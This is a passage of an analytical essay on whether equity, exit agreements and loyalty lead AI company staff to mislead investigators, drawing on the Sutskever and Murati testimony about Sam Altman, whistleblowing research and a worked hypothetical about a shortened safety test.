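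Critics of the inquiry object mainly to how WilmerHale reported it. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that the directors who had dismissed Altman demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving the board, and that the lawyers delivered their findings only in oral briefings. He contrasts this with WilmerHale's inquiries into the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Some of the press assumed that a written report existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), for example, said that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but OpenAI's announcement mentions only briefings and a summary of findings.

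OpenAI's defence of the inquiry is mostly in that announcement, where the committee said it gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. Taylor told reporters the review had found that the old board acted in good faith. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board later had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow thinks the statement was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. The accuser is anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the matter. If WilmerHale had written a report, the later directors could have asked to read it.

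There can be ordinary reasons not to put such findings in writing. A document can leak, or an opponent in a lawsuit can try to obtain it. Sutskever had a similar fear in 2023, when he sent the old board his memo about Altman by disappearing email.

### What Sutskever and Murati said under oath

That memo became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. A magistrate ruled that the 2023 dismissal was relevant to the case, so the lawyers could question witnesses about it.

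*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records part of Sutskever's sworn testimony of 1 October 2025. He said he had written the 52-page memo because the independent directors asked for it, and that he had wanted them to dismiss Altman. On its first page, he alleged "a consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed to Musk's lawyer that this had been his view at the time. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

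OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo asking where the claims came from, and the answer was nearly always Murati. Sutskever had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo either, saying "it didn't occur to me". He said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

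Murati did have first-hand knowledge. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports her recorded deposition, which the court played on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she said "no". Asked if Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as worrying about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

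Sutskever's memo has a section on what seems to be the same episode, and in its heading he accuses Altman of lying to Murati about the safety board. WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety" may well be correct, since the directors could have treated the episode as evidence that they couldn't trust Altman, without worrying about the model itself. But someone who reads that finding in the summary would hardly guess that one of the alleged lies was about a safety review.

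Other parts of the testimony support the summary, including WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience, and he knew of no attempt by the directors to question the people his memo named. Outsiders can check these few points only because Musk happened to sue.

Altman denied the accusation of dishonesty at the trial. DW reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so."

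The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI neither confirms nor refutes what Murati and Sutskever said about Altman. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge dismissed the case, and PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk vowed to appeal.

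### Why the accounts differ

The documents suggest that neither Sutskever nor Murati changed their mind about Altman between 2023 and 2026, although the news from those years could give that impression. In the memo, written before the dismissal, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, and two years later he confirmed under oath that this had been his view at the time. Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Their sworn accounts differ mainly from their public actions in the days after the dismissal, when Sutskever expressed regret and Murati worked for Altman's return.

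Murati and Sutskever could both have been sincere in their public statements in November 2023. Murati testified that she backed Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever, who did not want OpenAI destroyed, recalled executives warning the board that this would happen if Altman stayed away. A person can think that a chief executive lies and still think that firing him went disastrously wrong. But an investigator relying only on their public statements would have badly misjudged what they thought of Altman's honesty.

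More harshly, Farrow attributes much of the silence of people who had once complained about Altman to cowardice. He says many "wanted in on the profit train", though he says he isn't singling out Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer told him not to say what it was worth, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The stake and the fees gave him reasons to go easy on the company, which makes his damaging testimony more credible.

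Both witnesses also have newer interests that could bias them against OpenAI. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, and these rivals might gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation. This can't explain the core of their accounts, because the memo and the screenshots date from 2023, when both still worked at OpenAI. But it might have affected their tone or what they chose to stress.

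Leaving the company probably mattered more. While WilmerHale was conducting interviews, Murati and Sutskever still worked at OpenAI and Altman was their boss again. They had left by the time they testified, although OpenAI's exit agreements had for a time also restricted what former staff could say.

The effect of the oath is harder to assess. It exposed both witnesses to prosecution for perjury, and a court case obliged them to answer questions they could otherwise have avoided. But the oath didn't make Sutskever's second-hand claims more reliable. Eddy, who was defending OpenAI and had a strong reason to challenge these claims, showed how weak some of them were by asking him specific questions with the memo in front of him. Musk's lawyer had just as strong a reason to bring out what hurt Altman. WilmerHale also had documents, but no opposing lawyer tested the answers in its interviews.

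The comparisons above are between the testimony and what Murati and Sutskever said or did elsewhere in 2023. They don't include what the two told WilmerHale, the committee's law firm. Sutskever confirmed that the firm interviewed him, but the published part of his deposition doesn't cover what he said to it. OpenAI's summary says the firm interviewed executives but doesn't name them.

There is no public finding that any employee lied to WilmerHale. OpenAI thanked its staff for cooperating, and Farrow's complaint is about what the lawyers didn't write down. There is also no public evidence that employees told WilmerHale everything they knew. Sutskever and others may have given the lawyers the whole story, including the safety review, and the summary left it out. In that case the interviews worked and OpenAI published too little. Or employees may have held back because Altman was running the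 company again, and the lawyers never heard some of what came out in court. Then even a full report would have been incomplete, and the remedy would be to change how investigators question and protect staff. An outsider can't tell which happened. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

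## Does owning shares keep employees quiet?

Farrow's suspicion that money kept people at OpenAI quiet is common. An employee who owns part of a company loses money when bad news about it comes out, and so has a reason to keep that news from an investigator. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by studying which employees become whistleblowers in cases of accounting fraud, meaning that they report wrongdoing without being asked. This research bears only indirectly on whether employees lie in interviews, because many people who would never contact a regulator might still tell the truth if one questioned them.

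Most of the research concerns stock options. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price. If that price is $20 and the share trades at $30, the option is worth $10 to someone who can use it today. If the share then falls by 10%, to $27, the option's value falls by 30%, to $7. Bad news therefore costs an option holder a larger fraction of their holding than it costs a shareholder.

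### Companies that misreported their accounts

The most direct evidence comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). The paper compares companies that shareholders sued for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with all the companies in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) reports 784 cases against 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. Accounts that give different sample sizes are counting either cases or companies.

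Posner (2016) reports that the sued companies granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.17% of total shares before the misreporting began, 2.49% during it, and 1.67% after it became public. The comparison companies granted an average of 1.62%. During the misreporting, the sued companies where no employee went to a regulator or the press granted an average of 2.44%, which is 78% more than the 1.37% granted at those where an employee did. Employees at the companies where nobody came forward also held more options in total, averaging 6.14% of shares against 3.47%.

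Call and colleagues think managers were discouraging whistleblowing. One of the researchers told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." This is plausible because companies usually set an option's strike price at the market price on the grant date. An option granted during a fraud therefore has an inflated strike price and will probably be worthless once the fraud comes out.

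But the sued companies already granted more options than the comparison companies before the misreporting began. The gap was 0.55 percentage points before the misreporting and 0.87 points during it, so nearly two thirds of it was there from the start. Only the increase from 2.17% to 2.49%, a rise of about 15%, might have bought silence. Fortune (2017) gives a similar figure, 14%, for the extra options.

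### Sloan's objection

The accounting scholar Richard Sloan replied to the study in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). He calls the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues also describe their evidence as "circumstantial", because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke up or didn't.

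Sloan offered two other explanations for why misreporting and option grants might go together. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options to save money, and may also misreport its finances because it is in trouble. Or a company that has inflated its share price may find options a cheap way to pay people while the price stays high. In either case, grants would be higher during the misreporting even though the company didn't intend them to keep employees quiet.

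These explanations account for the timing of the grants better than for the gap between companies with and without a whistleblower. That gap might come from differences in the type of company. Some of the whistleblowers brought lawsuits on the government's behalf, which requires a fraud against the government. If companies that sell to the government grant fewer options, whistleblowers would turn up more often at companies with small grants, even if options had no effect on employees' willingness to talk. The averages alone can't rule this out.

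Giving options to thousands of employees is also an odd way to buy silence when perhaps a dozen people in the accounts department know about the fraud. A quiet bonus for those dozen would be much cheaper, though managers might grant options widely if they couldn't tell who knew.

However, the study's sample, like the documented cases, leaves out concealments that were never discovered. If stock options sometimes keep everyone who knows quiet, the study understates their effect.

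Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both of Sloan's explanations on a related question. They used 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016, most presumably without fraud, and controlled for fixed differences between companies. When rank-and-file options increased, so did earnings management, which means using accounting judgements or business decisions to make results look better than they are. Companies did this mostly through business decisions, such as selling on overly generous credit or making more goods than they needed so that each appeared to cost less. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the result.

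This makes Sloan's alternatives somewhat less likely, but Holderness and colleagues measured earnings, not whether employees stayed quiet. They also couldn't tell whether ordinary employees or executives were responsible. They suggest in *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that ordinary employees have more opportunity than executives because they work closer to lending and production. The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards.

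### Asking people who hold options

An experiment can separate the effect of options from the effect of the type of company that grants them. For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets. The manager gets about 80% of their pay in options. Depending on the version, a quarter of these options would vest either the next day or in four years. The strike price was either below the share price, which made the options worth something, or above it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the superior through an anonymous hotline.

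They were most willing, at 6.04, when valuable options were about to vest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people keep quiet to protect money that is nearly theirs. People with worthless options that vested far in the future were second, at 5.80. The other averages in the paper imply roughly 5.4 or 5.5 for the two remaining groups. Scheetz and colleagues explain the pattern by how abstractly people think about near and distant events, but they hadn't found significant support for the half of the theory about distant events.

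Scheetz and colleagues also asked 216 people who were not told about any options. This group averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option group, a difference that could easily be chance. They read this as support for Sloan. The support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had held options at some point. Nearly everyone also claimed to be willing to report, which carries no risk in a survey.

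More worryingly, among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and 85% said they realised this was insider trading. Willingness to sell was not correlated with willingness to report, so some of these people would apparently do both.

Companies also pay in restricted stock, which employees can't sell until a set date. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock, but only when large rewards for whistleblowers were available. Without those rewards, restricted stock could discourage reporting. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) adds that longer vesting was associated with more whistleblowing at public companies and less at private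 ones. These results depend too much on the details to support a simple rule that employees with more shares are less honest.

### What a truthful answer costs

A calculation with invented numbers can show which details matter. Suppose Ines, the engineer who reran the safety test, holds $1 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. An investigator asks her why the test got shorter. She expects a truthful answer to cut the share price by 5% and to raise her chance of dismissal from zero to 10%. If she loses her job, she loses the unvested shares.

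The fall in the price costs her 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. Her unvested shares are then worth $950,000, and a 10% chance of losing them costs another $95,000. The expected loss is $195,000. In general, if she has *V* in vested shares and *U* in unvested ones, the price falls by a fraction *d*, and the chance of dismissal rises from zero to *q*, the expected loss is

*d*(*V* + *U*) + *q*(1 − *d*)*U*.

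| Situation | Expected cost of telling the truth |
|---|---|
| $1m vested, $1m unvested | $195,000 |
| All $2m vested | $100,000 |
| All $2m unvested | $290,000 |
| Ines has already sold the vested $1m | $145,000 |
| Her answer doesn't affect the share price | $100,000 |
| The news will come out whatever she says | $95,000 |

The total value of her shares is the same in the first three rows, but the cost nearly triples when all of them are unvested. Any shares can fall in price, but she can also lose unvested shares if her employer dismisses her. She could lose a large salary the same way, so a well-paid employee with no shares would have a similar reason for caution.

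The last two rows are probably closer to most real interviews. An answer about who attended a meeting won't affect the share price. If the investigator is already reading logs that contain both test runs, the price will fall whether or not Ines explains. In both cases her reason to keep quiet is the risk to her job.

The table leaves out the risk of lying. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the truth comes out anyway, and a 50% chance that the company dismisses Ines if she turns out to have lied. If the lie is never exposed, she keeps $2 million. If it is exposed, her shares are worth $1.425 million on average, after accounting for the fall in price and the risk of dismissal. Lying therefore leaves her with $1.54 million on average, which is $265,000 less than the $1.805 million she would have if she told the truth. With the other numbers unchanged, she does better by telling the truth whenever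 the chance of exposure is above about 34%. An investigator who makes it obvious that other evidence exists can change this calculation more than any plausible change in how the company pays her.

Ines might also have a conscience, or be afraid of prison. The calculation leaves out both.

### Owners who want bad news early

A shareholder can also want problems to come out, because hidden problems tend to get more expensive. Scheetz and colleagues argue that someone who expects to own the shares for years gains if a colleague stops fraud while it is small. In their experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of self-interest were more willing to report.

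The argument works for Ines under some conditions. Suppose that if she conceals the problem, it has a one in four chance of surfacing later as a disaster that cuts the share price by 40%. Her expected loss from silence is then $200,000, slightly more than the $195,000 she would lose by telling the truth. But this assumes she still holds the shares when the disaster comes. If she can sell everything next spring and the problem will take three years to surface, somebody else will bear the loss. Making employees hold their shares for longer encourages honesty only if the holding period is likely to outlast the secret. A shorter period may do harm, because it gives them a reason to keep the price up until they can sell.

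Some evidence from workplace safety suggests that employee ownership can help. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that options for ordinary employees led to lower injury rates. To separate cause from correlation, they used an accounting rule that made companies record options as an expense, which gave companies a reason unrelated to safety to change their grants. They attribute the result to employees staying longer and cooperating more. They also tested whether employees with options had simply stopped reporting dangers, and ruled that out.

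However, an injured worker knows about the injury, and colleagues usually notice it. A dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model might be known to only five people and hurt nobody for a year. I expect share ownership to encourage prevention in both cases, but it is much less likely to encourage disclosure of the dangerous ability.

### What AI company staff own

Employees at AI developers have far more at stake than the $2 million in the example. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the SEC on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 18 November. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts its employees' combined equity at $232 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), that figure covers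 about 1.77 billion shares promised under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest. At the offer price of $83, the total averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

The typical employee has much less than the average, which combines people who joined in 2021 with people who joined last summer. The total is also before tax and before the strike price that option holders must pay. Still, a 5% fall in the share price would cost an employee with the average holding about $2.2 million. But the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee whose wealth moves that much in a week may not think much about how one interview will affect it.

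Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares yet because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after a listing. Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders became eligible for sale on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that this release was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. More shares become eligible on 15 December, on three dates in January and February, and after each earnings report over the following year. An employee whom an outside evaluator interviews in early December 2026 may therefore be able to sell within weeks. If the interview turns up something serious, that employee has a reason to want the public to hear about it later.

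OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a purchase of about $7 billion in shares from current and former employees, completed by August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Earlier tender offers let staff sell $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. According to 李's *IPO前再套现*, OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 but gave no date for a listing.

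These sales reduce how much money employees could lose by answering truthfully. An employee who has sold $5 million of shares and bought a house and an index fund has less to fear from a fall in the share price. But people who know that a tender offer is coming have a reason to keep quiet until it closes, much as they would before the end of a lock-up. Some employees also keep their shares when they could sell. When Anthropic's employees had the chance earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after the listing. Those who kept their shares have more reason to care about problems that may surface in a few years.

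One employee's answer to investigators has less effect on the share price when the company is part of a larger group. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that the rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, another AI developer. If xAI's engineers hold SpaceX shares, their wealth also depends on rocket launches, so a failed safety test would affect it less than if they held shares in xAI alone.

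Nobody has published a study of whether equity makes AI company staff less candid with investigators. The size of the grants suggests that staff have a strong motive to hold back, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so. Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI and still gave damaging testimony about Altman, though he was obliged to answer as part of a court case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

For a time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing even their vested equity, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned.

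Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. According to AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he was risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. He described his decision on the forum LessWrong, and the practice became a public controversy. AIWI also cites a LessWrong post for the claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

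OpenAI's terms change the calculation. If Ines resigns, she loses her unvested $1 million whatever she does. Normally she would keep the vested $1 million and could say what she liked about the company, at the risk of lowering the share price. Under OpenAI's terms, refusing to sign could cost her the vested shares too. Even if she thought the company had only a 20% chance of carrying out the threat, her expected loss would be $200,000. That is slightly more than a truthful answer cost her in the original example, and she would incur it before she had told anyone anything.

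OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024, after the press reported on them. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made them the same promise. AIWI notes that only five people have been publicly confirmed as released, though others may have been released without announcing it. A former employee who never saw the release letter, or doesn't trust it, may still act as if the agreement were in force.

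I know of no public finding that an employee lied to an investigator because of these agreements. They would have done harm earlier, by discouraging former staff from saying things publicly that might have helped an investigator decide whom to interview. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he risked losing most of his family's wealth, so such a threat doesn't silence everyone, but more than 500 others had reportedly signed.

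Even without such terms, former employees of a private company may depend on it for a chance to sell their shares. A company that arranges a tender offer can decide who takes part, though OpenAI did include former staff in its August 2026 purchase. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, its former employees will be able to sell on the stock exchange without the company's permission.

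## Why do employees protect their leaders and colleagues?

Suppose Ines has sold all her shares and signed a contract with another company, so she can't lose money or her job over an investigator's questions about the shortened test. She might still protect Paul. He hired her, they have worked late together for three years, and she thinks he is a decent man who had a bad week.

Psychologists call this kind of attachment identification. Employees who identify with an organisation feel at one with it and, in a definition quoted in *How does job insecurity cause unethical pro-organizational behavior*, have "the experience of the organization's successes and failures as one's own". People can identify with a leader in much the same way. A loyal employee would mislead an investigator for the sake of the company or the leader even with nothing to gain, whereas an employee who is only frightened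 or protecting her pay has no reason to do so once the danger has passed.

Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. *Moving Beyond Initiative* argues that some employees who do wrong for their company act on a manager's orders or because they might lose their jobs, and that researchers had wrongly assumed they always act voluntarily. The Volkswagen and Audi employees who deleted files probably couldn't have said how much they did it for the company's sake.

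Loyalty to a leader can also conflict with loyalty to the company. *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* points out that employees who help a supervisor cover up mistakes deprive the organisation of a chance to correct them. This conflict matters most when the inquiry is about the person in charge. In WilmerHale's interviews, a witness loyal to OpenAI and a witness loyal to Altman could have had opposite reasons for choosing what to mention.

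### What employees admit in surveys

Most of the research concerns unethical pro-organisational behaviour, meaning wrongdoing intended to benefit the organisation or its members. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, tested in two field studies whether people who identify with their employer do more of it. They surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously, according to a BYU press release, *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*.

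Researchers usually measure this behaviour by asking people how far they agree with six statements. *Investigating the moral compensatory effect of unethical pro-organizational behavior on ethical voice* prints a past-tense version, in which one statement is that the employee, to help the organisation, "concealed information from the public that could be damaging to my organization". Others describe misrepresenting the truth to make the organisation look good, keeping negative information about its products from customers, and recommending an incompetent colleague to another employer to get rid of them.

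None of the six statements mentions a regulator, a court or an auditor. Someone who would exaggerate a product's merits to a customer might still tell the truth under oath, so these surveys are only indirect evidence of how employees would testify.

Umphress and her colleagues had expected employees who identified strongly with their organisation to be more likely to behave this way, but they found this only among those who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the principle that people should return good treatment. They suggest that such employees may be expecting a future reward from the company. Bingham's explanation to BYU sounds more like gratitude, with employees feeling that they should be good to a company that has been good to them. The surveys can't separate these two motives, which could lead to different behaviour after an employee leaves. One who hoped for a reward should lose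 interest in protecting the company, but a grateful one might protect it for years.

In *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2024) pooled 31 samples from such surveys, covering 8,861 people. After correcting for unreliable measurement, they found a correlation of 0.188 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.251) between identification and unethical pro-organisational behaviour. The correlation was slightly stronger among men and did not vary with age or years of service.

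A correlation of 0.188 is small. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 employees with above-average identification would also be above average in this behaviour, compared with 44 of every 100 with below-average identification. An investigator who distrusted every employee with above-average identification would therefore be wrong nearly as often as right.

Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, asked whether loyalty is the main motive. If it is, the behaviour should correlate with traits and attitudes that make people want to help their employer; if people act mainly for themselves, it should correlate with selfish ones. The average correlation was 0.09 for the helpful traits and attitudes and 0.33 for the selfish ones, or roughly 53 against 47 and 61 against 39 by the same conversion as above. Steele and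 colleagues concluded that both motives exist but that the evidence favours self-interest. So an employee who says "I did it for the company" may well have acted partly out of self-interest.

These averages don't rule out loyalty as a motive, because identification with the organisation seems to predict the behaviour better than most of the other helpful motives. But in a master's thesis, *Not in my Occupation*, Coppins (2019) gave ethical dilemmas to 193 accountants and found no significant link between this identification and a willingness to do wrong for the organisation. Coppins also expected accountants who identified with their profession to be more scrupulous, and the data pointed that way, but too weakly to rule out chance.

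Loyalty and pressure may also work on people differently. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026), which covers 410 studies and 140,808 people, found that factors that attract employees to an organisation and factors that put them under stress were both associated with more of this behaviour. Identification better explained the link with attraction, while moral disengagement, the habit of switching off one's own moral standards, better explained the link with stress.

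### Admired leaders and feared ones

A transformational leader persuades people to work for a shared vision instead of their own interests. Many technology founders fit this description, at least in their admirers' eyes. *The Effect of Supervisor Identification on Unethical Pro-Supervisor Behavior* cites work by Effelsberg and colleagues that links this style of leadership to followers' unethical behaviour on the company's behalf. A plausible reason is that followers who have learned to put the vision first may also put it ahead of telling the truth.

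Even a leader's good character can lead employees to protect them. *Moral Leadership and Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior* (Wang and Li, 2019) surveyed 161 MBA students and 205 employees in China about leaders who behave morally. Such leaders made people identify more with their supervisor, which increased unethical behaviour meant to help the organisation, and take more responsibility, which reduced it. If Paul has always been honest and kind, Ines has more reason to want to protect him over one bad decision. Her sincere praise of him is therefore weak evidence about what he did on 3 March.

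Leaders who do wrong for the company tend to have staff who do the same. Zhang, He and Sun (2018) found this in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior*, using 227 sets of answers collected at different times from more than one source. But staff don't have to admire a leader to behave this way. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* combines 12 studies of 6,892 people and reports a moderate increase in such wrongdoing under leaders who exploit, bully or dominate their staff. If a team won't say anything against its boss, an investigator can't tell from this alone whether the team loves or fears him.

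### Experiments that measure actual lies

People answering a survey about a hypothetical case may not know, or may not admit, what they would do. Experimenters can instead give people a chance to lie and count how many do.

Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for dishonesty*, ran an experiment with 95 internal auditors at two conferences in Germany. Internal auditors' job is to report honestly on their own company. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. They then received an anonymous colleague's sheet, along with the correct solutions, and reported that colleague's score. For 50 of the auditors, these reports alone determined how much money people received, and the experimenters told them that misreporting would have no consequences.

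| Pay rule | What the reporter gained by inflating the colleague's score | Average report compared with the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Each auditor earns €2 per point of their own | Nothing | About the same (6.07 points against 5.96) |
| Both earn €1 for every point the pair scores | €1 per point | 16.4% too high |
| The higher scorer earns €4 per point, the other nothing extra | A worse chance of winning | 22.1% too low |

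Under the team rule, 11 auditors gave their colleague a perfect score of ten, though only two colleagues had earned one. Still, 29 of the 50 reported truthfully under every rule. In the version published in 2020, Balafoutas and colleagues add that they found the same pattern of misreporting among students.

The team result looks more like self-interest than loyalty. In the first row of the table, an auditor could have given a colleague €2 for every invented point, at the experimenters' expense, but on average the auditors didn't. They inflated scores when they got a share of the money, and the same group marked colleagues down when that paid better. However, the auditors didn't know whose sheet they were marking, so they had nobody in particular to be loyal to. The experiment shows that a shared reward can make professional auditors lie, but it didn't test what they would do for a friend.

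*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments in which people could lie together, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. People lied more when more money was at stake and when no third party suffered for it. In an article for a general audience, Leib adds that dishonesty spreads within a group. The experimenters formed most of the groups for the experiments, so those groups had no history of shared work or favours.

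Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, studied loyalty more directly. They argue that reporting a wrongdoer sets fairness (treating everyone the same) against loyalty (giving one's own group special treatment). People who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing, and prompting people to endorse fairness also made them more willing. When people recalled real decisions, those who had reported somebody tended to mention fairness, and those who hadn't tended to mention loyalty. This research fits Ines better than the auditors' experiment does, but it mostly measures what people say they would do, and people looking back may choose a flattering reason, such as saying they were loyal when they were scared.

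### Misleading an investigator without feeling like a liar

Umphress and Bingham (2011) propose in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* that loyal employees overlook the moral content of what they are doing, a process called neutralisation. This would explain how an honest person can give a misleading account without feeling guilty.

Ines might start by distrusting the outside evaluator. If she thinks he has already decided the company is reckless, she will expect him to twist whatever she says about the fifty questions, and leaving them out will seem like a way to prevent a misunderstanding. People with the "us versus them" attitude that Cruise's lawyers described can easily treat a question as an attack.

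She may also have come to see the events more charitably than she did in March, when she told Paul that the shorter test would prove nothing. She may have reasoned since then that Paul is careful and must have had a reason, and that some of the questions were badly worded. By June she may remember that week as the time the team cleaned up a test. If she tells the evaluator "We refined the question set before the final run" and believes it, she isn't lying, but the evaluator ends up just as wrong as if she had lied. If she still remembers her own warning and says the same thing to steer him away from it, she is paltering.

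An employee who misleads investigators to protect a leader or colleague may not feel bad afterwards. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reports that some researchers found employees were proud of having helped their organisation by acting unethically, though others found no link between such behaviour and pride.

### When the company's success seems to matter more than the truth

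Some people at AI developers believe that humanity's survival may depend on their work, a belief nobody at Volkswagen can have held about diesel sales. These people expect somebody to build extremely powerful AI soon, think it could kill everyone if the builder is careless, and joined the company they trusted most to get there first.

This belief could excuse almost anything, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ines thinks the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is one percentage point lower if her company wins the race than if a rival does. She also thinks a full answer about the fifty questions would lower her company's chance of winning by one percentage point. By her reckoning, telling the truth would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which in a world of eight billion people is an average of 800,000 deaths. Compared with that, giving a vague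 answer about a test or deleting a log would seem very minor to her.

This reasoning is weak because Ines made up both figures and nobody can check them. They also suit her, because they let her protect her friend and feel that she is saving the world. She has left out the failed test itself. If the model really can help a beginner make a biological weapon, hiding the result might raise the danger by far more than 1 in 10,000. By her own reasoning, she should then tell the evaluator everything.

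Leib found that groups are more honest when they think their lies hurt others. This may do less to prevent lying at an AI developer than elsewhere, because staff who believe their company makes the world safer can come to think that the investigation hurts others by slowing the company down.

There is little direct evidence about how often AI company staff reason like this when an investigator questions them. Murati's conduct at OpenAI supports part of the explanation, because she put the company's survival ahead of her doubts about Altman when she backed his return. But that was a decision about who should run the company, and it didn't stop her from giving damaging testimony about him later.

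### Loyal employees who spoke out

An employee who thinks that AI might kill everyone also has an unusually strong reason to report a failed safety test. Loyalty to the mission gives such an employee a reason to be loyal to the company only while the company seems to be serving that mission. If it no longer seems to be, the most committed employees may be the first to object.

Three cases at OpenAI contradict the theory that committed staff simply close ranks. Sutskever and Murati both wanted the company to survive, yet they gave the old board evidence against the chief executive. Kokotajlo joined to work on AI and its dangers, and he refused to promise not to criticise the company. But three people who spoke out are not a representative sample of everyone who cared about the mission, and Sutskever and Murati first took their complaints to the board rather than to an outsider.

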